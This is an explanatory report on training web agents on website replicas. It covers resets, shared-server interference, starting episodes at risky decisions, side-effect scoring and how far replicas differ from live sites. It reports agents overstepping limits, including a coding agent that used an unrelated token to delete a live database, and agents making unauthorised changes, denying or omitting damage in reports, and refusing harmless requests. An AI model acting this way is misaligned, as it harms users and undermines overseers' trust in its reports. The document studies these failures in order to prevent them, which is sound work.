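The order of the tasks determines which ones are affected by earlier changes, so shuffling them can change an agent's score even if its ability stays the same. *One Rollout Is All You Get* shuffles its tasks with a fixed seed, so every run uses the same order. This makes comparisons fairer, but two agents can still leave different changes behind, and the one that makes more mistakes makes its own later tasks harder.

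### Ordering tasks and checking requests

BrowserGym, a toolkit that gives researchers one interface to several web benchmarks, controls the order in which tasks run. According to *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024), its data for WebArena includes a dependency graph of which tasks must finish before others begin. The toolkit also restores the containers before it evaluates the next agent.

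The graph reduces known conflicts but makes runs much slower. The toolkit can run up to 20 tasks at once on a laptop and 50 to 100 on a large server, but WebArena's dependencies cut this to between two and four. A graph made in advance also can't cover every mistake an agent might make, such as deleting the wrong customer's review.

Ordering helps little with GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task. Those attempts are especially likely to conflict because they all try to change the same records.

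WebArena-Verified, from ServiceNow, has simpler reset commands, which make it more practical to reset a site between tasks. It also changes the scoring so that, for some tasks, the verifier checks for a particular request from the agent's own browser, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026). On those tasks, an agent that did nothing would no longer be rewarded for a forum post left by an earlier agent.

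Checking requests doesn't repair the starting state, however, and only a reset does. If an earlier agent has already liked the three posts, a sensible agent fails the check because it has no reason to send a request. If an earlier agent's changes have altered the correct answer to a question, the reference answer is still wrong.

WebArena-Verified also labels each task by type, which *Environment Maps* (2026) lists as retrieving information, changing data and navigating. These labels alone aren't enough to decide when a reset is safe to skip, because an agent with a retrieval task can still change data by clicking the wrong button. A safer rule would be to reset the site after any episode whose recorded network traffic includes a request that might have written something.

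### Did WebAgent-R1's agents share a server?

In *WebAgent-R1*, Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained agents on WebArena with a version of GRPO for multi-step tasks. The success rate of an eight-billion-parameter model rose from 8.5% to 44.8% on WebArena-Lite, the same 165-task subset.

Lu and colleagues later criticised the training setup for letting several agents use one web server, which they say "can lead to interference and unstable training". They describe a risk, not an observed failure.

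In the original paper, Wei and colleagues start a separate browser for each rollout in a group. Each browser has its own cookies, and all open the same starting page. They do not say whether each browser had its own server or shared one, or when the servers were reset.

Episodes can affect each other even when each runs in a separate browser. Eight browsers signed in as WebArena's one prepared shopper share a cart, because Magento stores the cart under the customer's account. If they all load the same saved cookie, they also share a login session, so an agent that signs out can sign out the other seven.

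Wei and colleagues discuss a similar dependence between tasks. In their example, an agent has to log out and then edit the user's profile, which it can no longer reach. They argue that an agent should learn to handle such changes by practising on the site in its current state.

People do return to old items in their carts and expired logins, so this argument has some merit. But an agent can practise with untidy starting states without carry-over between episodes. The researcher can give one group of rollouts an empty cart and another group a cart with an old kettle in it, as long as every rollout within a group starts from the same state and the verifier accounts for that state.

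The training results don't show whether interference occurred. A smaller, three-billion-parameter model's overall success rate rose from 20.0% after imitating demonstrations to 33.9% after reinforcement learning, so any interference did not prevent learning. On the forum, its success rate fell from 42.1% (8 of 19 tasks) to 26.3% (5 of 19). Leftover votes or the posting limit could explain this drop, but so could chance, given how few tasks there were.

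Lu and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on isolated servers. It averaged 57.3% across three sites, compared with 51.8% for WebAgent-R1's larger model. But they also used a different base model and described pages to it differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much isolation contributed.

### Eight agents and one cart

Suppose GRPO runs eight agents signed in as the same customer, so they share one cart, which starts empty. Their task is to finish with exactly one mug in the cart. Each agent finds the mug, clicks "Add to Cart" once and stops.

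The first agent finishes before any of the others has added a mug. The verifier finds one mug and gives a reward of 1. By the time the second agent finishes, the cart contains at least two, so it and the six agents after it get 0. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, which gives these advantages:

| | Mugs the agent added | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent to finish | 1 | 1 | +2.65 |
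| Each of the other seven | 1 | 0 | −0.38 |

All eight agents acted correctly. With separate carts, each would have earned a reward of 1, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have barely changed.

The eight advantages add up to zero, so if the rollouts were identical, their effects on the model would largely cancel out. But the rollouts differ, and the one that finishes first is likely to be short, perhaps because its agent didn't check the mug's size or read the delivery terms. Over many groups, training could teach the model to hurry.

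The effect on training depends on when the agents act. If all eight agents add their mugs before the verifier first runs, every reward is 0 and the group provides almost no training signal. If one agent opens the cart, sees three mugs and removes two, it may pass while causing another agent to fail. Training would then reward deleting unexpected items, which a customer on a live website might have wanted.

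### When can agents share a server?

Agents can share a server safely if none of them can change anything that another agent sees or that a verifier checks. Lu and colleagues note that WebArena's map and Wikipedia tasks are read-only and gain nothing from isolation. On the shopping site, even an agent answering a question about past orders can share a server safely only if no other agent there places an order.

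Separate accounts protect data that belongs to one user. In *OSWorld 2.0*, where a cookie determines which data a visitor sees, several agents can use one application at once without changing each other's records. In a shop, separate accounts would keep carts and order histories apart, so the eight agents in the mug example would all pass.

Separate accounts would not fully isolate episodes, because customers with different accounts still buy from the same stock, and one agent can buy the last kettle before another gets to it. The problem is greater on a forum, because people post there for others to see. A WebArena task to upvote the newest post in the "deeplearning" section has a different target as soon as any other user posts there.

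*AMBER* gives each rollout private containers only for the sites that its task can change, and rollouts share the other sites. No WebArena task changes more than two sites, so one host machine can run eight isolated rollouts at a time. The system removes a rollout's containers before giving its place on the host to a new rollout, so changes also don't carry over from one rollout to the next. The researchers left GitLab out because its containers became unstable when many started at once.

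### Testing a reset

A site can look clean after a reset and still contain leftovers, so researchers need a test that exercises it. One way is to run the same scripted episode twice, with a reset in between:

1. Start a new copy of the site. Save a database dump and a set of important pages.
2. Run a fixed script that changes many kinds of data. On the shop it might add a mug to the cart, place an order and sign out. On the forum it might vote, upload a picture and post until it reaches the limit.
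3. Save every page that the script visits, then a second dump.
4. Reset the site and compare its dump and pages with those from step 1.
5. Run the same script again and compare the results with those from step 3.

The comparison in step 4 finds leftover records. Step 5 can reveal leftovers outside the database, such as an old search result or a queued email that alters an order. If the forum refuses a post earlier in the second run than in the first, the reset has not cleared the count of posts toward the posting limit.

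BrowserGym's companion software has a tool for the second half of this test. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* describes an agent that repeats the recorded actions of an earlier run and highlights any differences in what it observes. The first few differences are usually the most informative, because one early change can make everything after it diverge. The developers intended the tool for finding changes in benchmarks over time, but it works equally well for checking resets.

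Some differences are normal, such as those in times, session IDs and security tokens. To identify them, the researcher can run the script on two new copies of the site and ignore whatever differs between the copies. It's also worth running the test once without the reset. If the comparison then finds no other differences, the test is too weak to detect changes left by an earlier episode.

To test for carry-over between parallel episodes, a researcher can have one agent write an unusual word in a review, a post and a delivery address while a second agent follows a fixed script. The word should not appear in the second agent's pages or database, and the second agent's results should match those it gets when it runs alone.

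During training, a quicker check is to run the verifier before the agent acts. If a task requires a change and the verifier already returns success, either a change from an earlier episode is still in place or the verifier is faulty.

Detecting rare leaks takes many tests. If a reset fails one time in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. A hundred tests without a failure would only make a failure rate above about 3% unlikely, so a training run with 24,000 resets could still contain hundreds of contaminated episodes.

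## How can an episode begin just before a costly mistake?

A reset can put a replica in any state the researcher can build or save, including one in which the agent is one click away from deleting the wrong code repository. Starting episodes there lets the agent practise a decision it would otherwise almost never face.

### Why ordinary training includes few costly mistakes

Few of an agent's steps change any data, and most of those changes are harmless. Suppose one episode in 500 contains a decision that could cause serious damage. Collecting 100 such decisions would take about 50,000 episodes, but only 100 if every episode started at the decision.

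GRPO makes the shortage worse because it learns from differences within a group of rollouts. Suppose the agent chooses wrongly in a quarter of these decisions, so one ordinary episode in 2,000 contains the mistake. The probability that a group of eight ordinary rollouts includes at least one such mistake is:

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^8 \approx 0.004$$

If all eight rollouts start at the decision, the group provides a signal unless all the agents choose correctly or all choose wrongly:

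$$1 - 0.75^8 - 0.25^8 \approx 0.90$$

The share of groups that teach the model something about this mistake rises from about one in 250 to nine in ten.

The real rate may be even lower. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), a blog post about coding agents, reports that the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulations was 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. If those rates are per episode, collecting 100 examples from GPT-5.6 Sol would take more than 500,000 episodes.

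Rare mistakes can still do serious damage. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe an incident at PocketOS, where a coding agent had trouble with a credential during a task on a test system. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own copies.

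### Three ways to reach the decision

To start an episode in the middle of a task, the researcher needs more than a consistent server and browser. The model also receives a record of what it has done so far, and that record has to match the page in front of it. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* therefore defines a saved state at step t as four things:

$$c_t = (x, h_t, o_t, e_t)$$

Here x is the task, h is the agent's record of its earlier steps, o is its current observation and e points to the saved environment. The task, record and observation are only text and images, so they are easy to store. The methods below differ mainly in how they recreate the environment.

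#### Writing the state into the database

State injection means writing the chosen starting state directly into the replica. Wang and colleagues use it throughout CUA-Gym. For each task, one coding agent writes two scripts, one that creates the starting state and one that creates a correctly finished state. A second agent, which cannot see those scripts, writes the verifier. The system keeps the task only if the verifier can distinguish the two states.

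This method is usually fast because nobody has to click through the site, and a researcher can make many variants by changing a few names or dates. CUA-Gym's applications also keep each change, upload and reset within one session, so agents with different starting states can share a running application.

The main risk of injecting state directly into the database is that it bypasses the checks an application normally makes. In GitLab, for example, adding a row to the projects table doesn't create a repository on disk, so the project's page might show an error. Creating the project through GitLab's API avoids this. Injection also leaves the browser on whatever page it had open, and the agent has no history of earlier steps.

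#### Repeating the earlier actions

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that tries several actions, estimates how promising each result is, and continues from the best one. This requires returning to earlier states, which the software does by resetting the site and repeating the actions that led there. The Back button would be quicker, but it can lose the scroll position and any text the agent has typed.

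Replay sends every action through the real application, so the cookies, security tokens and browser history normally match the server. But replay takes longer as the number of steps grows. On CUA-Gym's applications, *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* measured 11.3 seconds to replay ten steps and 3.21 seconds to restore a saved state.

Longer replays also fail more often. If each step has a 99% chance of working as before, a ten-step replay succeeds about 90% of the time and a thirty-step replay about 74%. A slow page or a changed list order can send a click to the wrong place.

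*WebOperator* (2025) reduces this risk by replaying the actions in a second browser tab and comparing each page with a saved copy. If a page differs, the software stops and leaves the original tab unchanged. But both tabs use the same server, so replaying a purchase would place another order. In training, each replay therefore needs its own freshly reset replica.

#### Cloning the running site and browser

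The third method copies a site while it is running. Lu and colleagues note that Incus, the container software in WebServ, can clone running containers, which lets researchers save a server's state and branch from it. They describe WebServ as managing paired browsers and servers, but they explain cloning only for the server. They measured the 1.78 seconds when launching a new shop, so it doesn't show how long cloning a busy one would take.

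The browser must be copied at the same moment as the application. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* saves the browser's memory and the application together, which is how it reaches 3.21 seconds. GitLab would probably take longer because it runs many more programs than a CUA-Gym application.

Coding agents are easier to copy than browser agents. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training coding agents, allows no background programs to run between an agent's turns, so everything that matters is on disk. It can restore the files on a fresh virtual machine without restoring the memory. This doesn't work for a browser with a half-completed form, because the form's contents are in memory.

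Running eight branches at once can also use a lot of memory. *BunshinRL* (2026) lets branches share memory that none of them has changed. In its tests, a competing system called AgentENV used 1.5 to 2.8 GB more than BunshinRL at every branch count.

#### The agent's record of its earlier steps

Restoring an environment with the wrong record can mislead the agent as badly as a stale cookie. *Planarian* restores the environment but leaves the record unchanged, so that a deployed agent can learn from its failed attempt. In training, one agent would then know the outcome of a choice that the others still have to make. *SPROUT* instead saves the matching record with each snapshot and restores both.

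Researchers who use state injection have to write the record themselves or leave it empty. An invented record can change the agent's behaviour in ways unrelated to the current page. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) added examples of refusals to agents' histories and then gave the agents ordinary tasks. The effect varied a good deal between models. With 20 refusals in its history, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% of these tasks, up from none, while Qwen3-30B-A3B refused only 0.8%.

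| | State injection | Action replay | Cloning server and browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually fast | 11.3 s for ten steps on CUA-Gym's applications | 3.21 s on the same applications |
| Reliability | Good if the researcher writes every related record | Falls with each extra step | Good if all the copies come from the same moment |
| What can become inconsistent | Database, files, search index and open page | Page content, times and record numbers | Network connections, clocks and outside services |
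| Agent's record | Empty or invented | Recorded again during the replay | Saved and copied with the snapshot |

A researcher can combine these methods by injecting the unusual records, replaying a few clicks to open the right page, and then cloning the resulting state for every rollout.

### Deleting a project on a GitLab replica

Suppose a GitLab user owns two active projects, `payments-demo-eu` and `payments-demo-us`, and tells an agent, "Delete the payments demo project. We don't need it any more." Nothing on the site shows which project the user means.

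The agent has searched for "payments demo", opened the first result and gone to its settings. The deletion dialog for `payments-demo-eu` is open, and GitLab requires the project's name as confirmation. The agent should ask the user which project to delete.

| Part | What the researcher sets up | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Server records | The user, both projects with their code, issues and members, and 12 unrelated projects | The request may not be ambiguous, or pages may be broken |
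| Login | A session on the server and the matching cookie in the browser | GitLab shows the login page |
| Open page | The settings page with the dialog open, its text box empty and a valid security token | GitLab rejects the deletion |
| Browser history | The project list, search results and project page | The agent can't go back to check |
| Agent's record | The request and the earlier steps, including the search page that listed both projects | The agent may not know that a second project exists |
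| Clock | The same date in the browser and on the server | The login may have expired |

The agent's record is especially important here because, without the search results, the agent would see only one plausible project and could reasonably interpret the request as asking to delete it. Training would then penalize the agent for missing something it had no reason to suspect.

To build this state and branch from it, the researcher can:

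1. Reset GitLab and create the projects through its programming interface.
2. Sign in with a new browser and run a script that searches, opens the first result and opens the deletion dialog. Save every action and page in the format the agent normally receives.
3. Check that the dialog names `payments-demo-eu`, that both projects exist and that no background jobs are waiting.
4. Take a snapshot of the server and browser at the same moment, and store the agent's record with it.
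5. Restore the snapshot eight times, each with its own server and browser.
6. Give each agent the same record and let it continue.

The eight rollouts might end like this:

| What the agent does | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks which project the user means and changes nothing | 3 | 1 | +1.29 |
| Deletes `payments-demo-eu` | 3 | 0 | −0.77 |
| Goes back and deletes `payments-demo-us` | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |
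| Stops without deleting anything or asking | 1 | 0 | −0.77 |

An agent in WebArena can end an episode with a written answer, which it can use to ask the user a question. An agent that stops without asking gets no reward because the user still doesn't know what is needed.

The update should apply only to the new actions. A script produced the earlier steps, and all eight rollouts share them, so they provide no evidence about which choice was better. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* likewise shows the model an expert's earlier steps but trains it only on its own response.

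### Scoring side effects by comparing databases

The request could instead be "Delete `payments-demo-us` and tell me when it's done", with the dialog for `payments-demo-eu` still open. An agent might confirm the deletion without reading the name, notice the mistake, delete the right project as well and report that the job is done.

A check of the final answer would accept this episode. So would a verifier that looks up `payments-demo-us` and finds it gone. A comparison of the database before and after the episode shows the damage:

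| Records | Before | Expected after | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Issues | 320 | 309 | 251 |
| Project members | 41 | 38 | 33 |

The extra project, 58 issues and five memberships belonged to `payments-demo-eu`. The verifier should compare individual records, because a change doesn't always alter the totals. For example, the issue count stays the same if the agent deletes one issue and creates another.

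It also needs a list of the changes that the user permitted. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests agents on email, calendar and support-ticket tasks, defines the side effects of a rollout τ as:

$$CD(\tau) = W(\tau) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

W is the set of changes the agent made. The explicit set contains what the user authorised, and the implicit set contains routine bookkeeping. In the GitLab example, the user authorised the deletion of `payments-demo-us` and everything inside it, and an updated "last active" time is bookkeeping. If any change remains in W after the verifier removes both sets, the reward is 0. For the original ambiguous request, the explicit set is empty, so any deletion counts as a violation.

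In 2,211 runs with 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal also included an unauthorised change. The figure was 4.1% without ambiguous tasks, some of which have no goal that an agent could fail to meet. On the ambiguous tasks, agents made a change before asking in 38.8% of runs, even though their instructions told them to ask.

Other tests have found larger gaps. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) added checks of the computer's final state to the usual success tests for desktop tasks. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. These tasks are meant to test safety, so the 37.8% figure is not an estimate of how often agents cause damage in ordinary use.

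An agent's own report is also a poor substitute for checking the data. Kaya and colleagues gave small models database tasks that contained hazards. When agents caused damage, they failed to give a usable report at least a fifth of the time, usually because they had run out of turns. At least 4% of the reports they did write missed or denied the change.

#### What a database comparison can miss

GitLab deletes projects in a background job, so the verifier has to wait for the queue to empty before it compares anything. Some versions keep a deleted project for a grace period, so on those versions the verifier should count a project marked for deletion as deleted. GitLab stores code on disk rather than in its database, so the verifier should also compare the latest commit on every branch.

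Comparing the start and end of an episode can't reveal a change that the agent reversed. For example, an agent might make a private project public, then make it private again after strangers have had time to copy it. Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, therefore check for hazards after every step. On its website replicas, *Mage-VL-Cowork* checks the agent's actions and page visits as well as the final database.

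For a large database, a researcher can also mark records that no agent should touch. Kaya and colleagues mark every fiftieth record as being under a legal hold and check whether it survives. They identify each record by its original fields, so adding a new field as part of a task doesn't count as damage.

The hardest part is deciding what the user permitted. In one of Kaya and colleagues' tasks, the agent gets a list of the tables an application uses and an instruction to remove anything else. The list omits a backup copy of the orders table. In 215 of the study's 392 trials with lasting losses, the agent lost only that copy. A database comparison can show that the backup is gone, but whether deleting it was a mistake depends on how one reads the request.

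### Studies that train agents this way

Only indirect evidence supports the idea that starting episodes at risky moments prevents costly mistakes. The closest studies test parts of it, but with different aims or different kinds of agent.

*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* starts training in the middle of tasks, though its aim is to make agents more capable rather than safer. It first trains the model on single actions at selected points. It then lets the model finish a task from a late point and moves the starting point earlier as the model improves. All the tests start at the beginning of a task. The model's average success rate on 60 CUA-Gym tasks it had not trained on rose from 47.1% to 57.9%, while ordinary GRPO reached 45.8%.

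This suggests that practice in the middle of a task can help with the whole task. But the method also learns from a stronger model's successful runs, which ordinary GRPO did not have. Imitating those runs without reinforcement learning gave 50.8%, so the saved states probably don't explain the entire difference.

The way the study chooses its starting points would also need to change for safety training. It samples N actions at a point and measures how often two of them differ:

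$$\hat{D} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j n_j(n_j - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

Here n_j is the number of samples that chose action j. The study keeps points where the result is above 0.45. If six of eight samples close the deletion dialog and two confirm the deletion, the result is 0.43, and the study would discard the point. If all eight confirm the deletion, the result is 0, and the study would discard that point too. Selecting points where the model would consistently delete the wrong project therefore requires a rule based on the possible damage.

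To train agents for safety, Kang and colleagues add a hazard to the starting state of an ordinary computer task. The hazard might be a deceptive pop-up, a phishing page or an unrelated password. The user's request stays the same, and it must still be possible to complete the task safely. After learning from demonstrations, some of which showed how to continue safely past a hazard, their nine-billion-parameter model avoided 66.3% of the attacks in a separate safety test.

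The model then went through reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, after which it avoided 64.3%. The safer behaviour mostly survived this further training, but the model never did reinforcement learning on the tasks with added hazards.

OpenAI has used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent on staged conflicts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During training, OpenAI therefore had a simulated user make edits that conflicted with the model's work, and rewarded the model for not undoing them. The purpose is similar to that of the GitLab example, but the conflict arose during an episode and involved files, not a website.

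### Are staged decisions too artificial?

A technically consistent state can still be one that no agent would reach. If every dangerous episode starts with an open dialog and an unusually short record, the model might learn to be careful only when it sees those clues, and behave no differently on a live website.

Researchers can take starting states from real rollouts by saving a snapshot after each step, finding the episodes that caused unauthorised changes, and restoring the snapshot from the step before the damage. *DeltaBox* saves an environment while the agent is waiting for the language model's next reply, so the snapshot adds little delay. *SPROUT* stores only the data that changed during each turn.

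At the assumed rate of one mistake per 2,000 episodes, a training run with 24,000 episodes would produce about 12 of these states. Hundreds of rollouts could start from each one. Staged states would still be useful for mistakes that haven't happened yet or that other people's agents have made, such as the one at PocketOS.

It also helps to start some episodes several steps earlier. An agent that always begins at the deletion dialog can learn to close it but gets no practice noticing the two similar names in the search results. Starting at the search page takes longer and produces fewer mistakes per rollout, but it lets the agent learn to avoid the dangerous page altogether.

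### Could frequent danger make agents too cautious?

Starting episodes just before risky decisions makes those decisions more common in training than in ordinary use. If half of all training episodes contain an ambiguous deletion, the model may learn to treat clear requests as ambiguous. Suppose it then asks an unnecessary question in 5% of ordinary episodes, and a risky decision comes up once every 500 episodes. The user would answer about 25 unnecessary questions for each decision where caution might help.

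Rewarding agents only for avoiding harm would encourage them to refuse or abandon tasks they could finish safely. In *SafeSearch* (2025), a study of agents that search for information, removing the reward for helpfulness more than doubled the rate at which an agent refused harmless requests. Kang and colleagues multiply the completion score by the safety score, so an agent that abandons a task it could have finished safely gets no credit. They also found that examples of refusals produced most of the improvement in avoiding attacks, while examples of continuing safely did more to keep the agent useful.

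The GitLab snapshot can serve for both kinds of practice, because changing the request is enough to change the right action:

| Request | Project in the open dialog | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| "Delete the payments demo project" | `payments-demo-eu` | Ask which project |
| "Delete `payments-demo-us`" | `payments-demo-eu` | Close the dialog and find the other project |
| "Delete `payments-demo-eu`" | `payments-demo-eu` | Confirm the deletion |

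Each GRPO group should use only one of these requests so that its rewards remain comparable. The dialog looks the same in all three cases, so the agent can't work out what to do from the dialog alone. An agent that always asks would be rewarded only for the ambiguous request, and one that always confirms would be rewarded only when the dialog shows the project the user wants to delete.

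## How far do replicas differ from live websites?

Practising on a replica of GitLab's deletion dialog helps an agent only if the live dialog works in much the same way. The difference between a replica and its live website in looks, content or behaviour is called the fidelity gap. It arises because builders leave things out or get them wrong, and because the live website later changes while the replica stays fixed.

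Let R be the replica, W₀ the live website on the day of the copy and W_t the same website t months later. If d measures the difference between two sites, then:

$$d(R, W_t) \le d(R, W_0) + d(W_0, W_t)$$

Building the replica more carefully reduces the first term on the right. The second term depends on how quickly the owner changes the live website, so even a perfect copy becomes outdated, and only rebuilding it brings it up to date.

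### Defects on the first day

*WebHarbor*'s pilot study of 26 machine-built sites found broken or shallow interactions in 14 and visual defects, such as images that didn't match their descriptions, in 13. Human reviewers found these problems during construction, so the finished replicas should be better.

Xie and colleagues compared finished replicas with saved pages from the live websites, using 14 page states from five sites that both they and *WebHarbor* had copied. They measured similarity on three scales, where 1 means identical.

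| Measure | *WebHarbor* | WebAnything |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of individual pixels | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Similarity of visual structure | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Overlap of text | 0.26 | 0.85 |

The text score is the least reliable because scripts ran under different conditions on the originals and the copies. Some of the difference may also come from the pages changing over time. If *WebHarbor* copied a news page on a different day from the saved reference, most of the headlines would differ even if the copy were perfect.

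*WebHarbor*'s replicas passed 76.7% of the functional tests, compared with 63.3% for WebAnything's. *WebHarbor*'s replicas still failed almost a quarter of the tests after human review, though some of the failed tests may have covered functions that *WebHarbor* left out on purpose because no task needed them.

For training, a missing function is usually worse than a wrong colour. An agent that reads the page can find a button that has moved, but it can't practise with one that does nothing. When a missing function makes a task fail, the failure also looks like the agent's mistake. Zhang and colleagues give this as a reason to verify generated websites before training.

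### WebArena's frozen software

WebArena's sites date from 2023. GitLab normally releases a new version every month, so by December 2026 WebArena's copy is about 40 releases behind. WebArena runs GitLab's own program, so most of the difference in software between its copy and the live site comes from age. WebArena's shop was not copied from a particular site, so its software was very different from that of live shops from the start.

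The replicas' repositories, forum posts and prices also date from 2023 or earlier, so an agent will find no newer products or discussions.

If an agent memorised the position of a menu item, a redesign makes that knowledge useless, but an agent that learned to read the menu can still find the item. Both methods earn the same reward in training on a layout that never changes, so a researcher can't tell from the training scores which one the agent learned.

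When *WebHarbor* checked WebVoyager's 2024 tasks in 2026, 22% were outdated, which gives a rough idea of how fast live websites change. But freezing a site can keep tasks tied to a past date usable. One WebVoyager task asks for flights from Lisbon to Singapore on 15 March 2024, which no live website can sell any more. A replica with a fixed date can offer them indefinitely, and *WebHarbor* tells its coding agents to set a reference date for tasks that depend on one.

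### Small catalogues and simple search

A difference between a replica and a live website matters most for training when it changes which action is correct, not just how the page looks. A difference in the amount of content often does this. *WebHarbor*'s instructions call for roughly 50 to 200 main items per site, in 5 to 15 categories. WebArena's shop has about 90,000 products, and large live shops have far more.

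An agent trained on a small replica has little reason to learn to use filters, reword a search or decide when to stop looking, because it can read every result. Suppose a search for a kettle returns 10 products on the replica and 2,000 on a live website that shows 50 per page. The agent would have to open 40 pages to see every product on the live website, so it needs those skills there.

Replica search engines are also simpler. Those in *WebHarbor* rank items by how many words they share with the query, ignoring common words. Such a search may miss a product listed as a "water boiler" when the agent types "kettle", whereas a commercial search engine may recognise the synonym.

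The results are also designed around the tasks. For each task, *WebHarbor* asks for between one and three items that meet every requirement and at least five that fail exactly one. An agent could learn to expect that a suitable product always exists, but on a live website the right answer may be that the shop doesn't sell one.

On a live website, an agent can also take shortcuts that a replica removes. Kar and colleagues note that agents can solve up to 51% of WebVoyager's tasks through search shortcuts. An agent confined to one replica has to use the site's own menus, which is better practice for tasks that need those menus but less like ordinary browsing.

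### Server logic and connected services

*WebHarbor* approximates features that run mostly in the browser, such as interactive maps and live price tickers, or replaces them with static versions. A static map may be good enough for finding an address, but not for a task that requires the agent to drag the map and wait for new results.

Replicas also tend to lack connections between websites. *MUZZLE* (2026), a study of attacks on web agents, notes that WebArena's applications don't interact. On the live web, paying may involve a bank's website, and creating an account at a shop may require a code sent by email. The agent has to leave the shop's site, find the code and return before it expires. The Zoo, a simulated web environment that *MUZZLE* describes, runs several connected applications on one network so that tasks can cross between them.

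Connections also make resets harder, because the researcher has to restore the shop and the email service to the same moment.

### Advertisements and fraudulent shops

A replica without advertisements also leaves out the scams that some advertisements lead to. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a live Google search for a "rolling tv on wheels" whose top sponsored result led to a fake shop. The shop used the name of the supermarket chain Aldi, which didn't sell the television. It also displayed invented trust certificates and claimed that stock was running out.

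An agent trained only on honest shopping sites has no reason to check who runs a site before paying. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and used them to test agents based on six language models. Depending on the model, the agents took the final harmful step, such as making a payment, in 11% to 35% of the scams.

When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam, the models recognised between 88% and 100% of the scams. So the agents could often identify fraud but didn't always act on that knowledge during an ordinary task. Training could change this if the training sites included some fraud.

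### Delays, payments and other people

Kar and colleagues serve their generated websites from their own machines and skip page animations. This reduces the time between an action and the next screenshot from about 1.5 seconds to between 50 and 150 milliseconds, and makes training 30–40% faster. But the agent rarely sees a half-loaded page during training, so on a live website it might conclude that a function doesn't exist because its button hasn't loaded, or click "Pay" again because nothing seems to have happened.

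*WebHarbor* acknowledges that its replicas can't fully reproduce changing content, personalised pages, access restrictions or outside services. The table lists several such differences and what each would require of an agent.

| Difference | Typical replica | Live website | What the agent has to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other users | Little changes unless the agent acts | Stock runs out and new posts appear | Check again before acting on an earlier observation |
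| Consent notices | Usually absent | A notice may cover the page | Choose the option the user would want |
| Bot checks | Absent | A CAPTCHA may block the way | Report the block and not invent an answer |
| Personalisation | A few prepared accounts | Results may depend on history and location | Not assume that everyone sees the same page |
| Payment | A simulated payment usually succeeds | The bank may decline it or ask for approval | Wait for approval, and check for an existing order before paying again |

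Builders can imitate some of the activity on a live website. In *WebHarbor*'s copy of Thumbtack, a marketplace for local services, one task asks the agent to message a cleaner about a future job, send a follow-up question and report both replies. No cleaner exists, so the replica has to supply the replies. A real cleaner might take a day to reply, or never reply, and the agent would then have to tell the user that the task was unfinished.

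Consent notices probably matter least, because an agent can learn to handle them in a few steps. Payments and other users matter more because they can change whether an action is safe to repeat, and a wrong guess can cost the user money.

### What the WebHarbor scores measure

*WebHarbor* compared four agents on live WebVoyager sites and on replicas of the same sites. All four scored higher on the replicas, and they ranked in the same order on both.

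| Agent | Live WebVoyager | Replicas of the same sites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |

The paper reports that all six pairs of agents ranked in the same order on the replicas as on the live sites. The pairs aren't independent, because they all come from the same four agents. Four agents can finish in only 24 different orders, so if the replica scores had nothing to do with the live ones, the order would still match about 4% of the time.

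The models' ranking on the replicas is also uncertain, because GPT-5.1 and the larger Qwen model are only 1.7 points apart. Even with 600 tasks, the standard error of a score near 75% would be about 1.8 points, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse their order.

The comparison covers the same sites but not necessarily the same tasks, because *WebHarbor* reuses WebVoyager tasks where possible and adds new ones. Some of the live scores also seem to come from an earlier study, since another table in the paper cites *OpenWebRL* for the 52.6%. That table lists 74.1% as the score of OpenWebRL's own agent, not of Orchard-4B. The two agents may have tied, or one of the labels may be wrong.

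*WebHarbor* attributes the higher replica scores to fewer outdated tasks and access problems. These probably explain part of the difference, but they can't explain all of it. If 22% of the live tasks were impossible and the two task sets were otherwise equally hard, dividing each live score by 0.78 would predict the replica score. This gives 71.7% for GPT-5.1, close to the actual 74.7%, but 95.0% for Orchard-4B, far above the actual 78.5%. The tasks, the scoring or the replicas themselves must also have affected the agents differently.

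The choice of tasks can affect scores more than whether a site is live. The four-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 62.8% on the replicas in this comparison but passed only 19.7% of *WebHarbor*'s separate 306-task test set, which also uses replicas. That test set covers many more sites, and its tasks often require logging in or making a lasting change.

A much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, came close to the maximum on the same 306 tasks, though its scores varied with the grading method. A judging agent, which reviews the rollout and can inspect the databases, passed 95.4% of its attempts with one set of browser tools and 95.7% with another. The scripted verifiers passed 86.7% and 83.0%, respectively. The paper's text reports that GPT-6 Astra scored above 95% on both measures, but the paper's results support this only for the judging agent.

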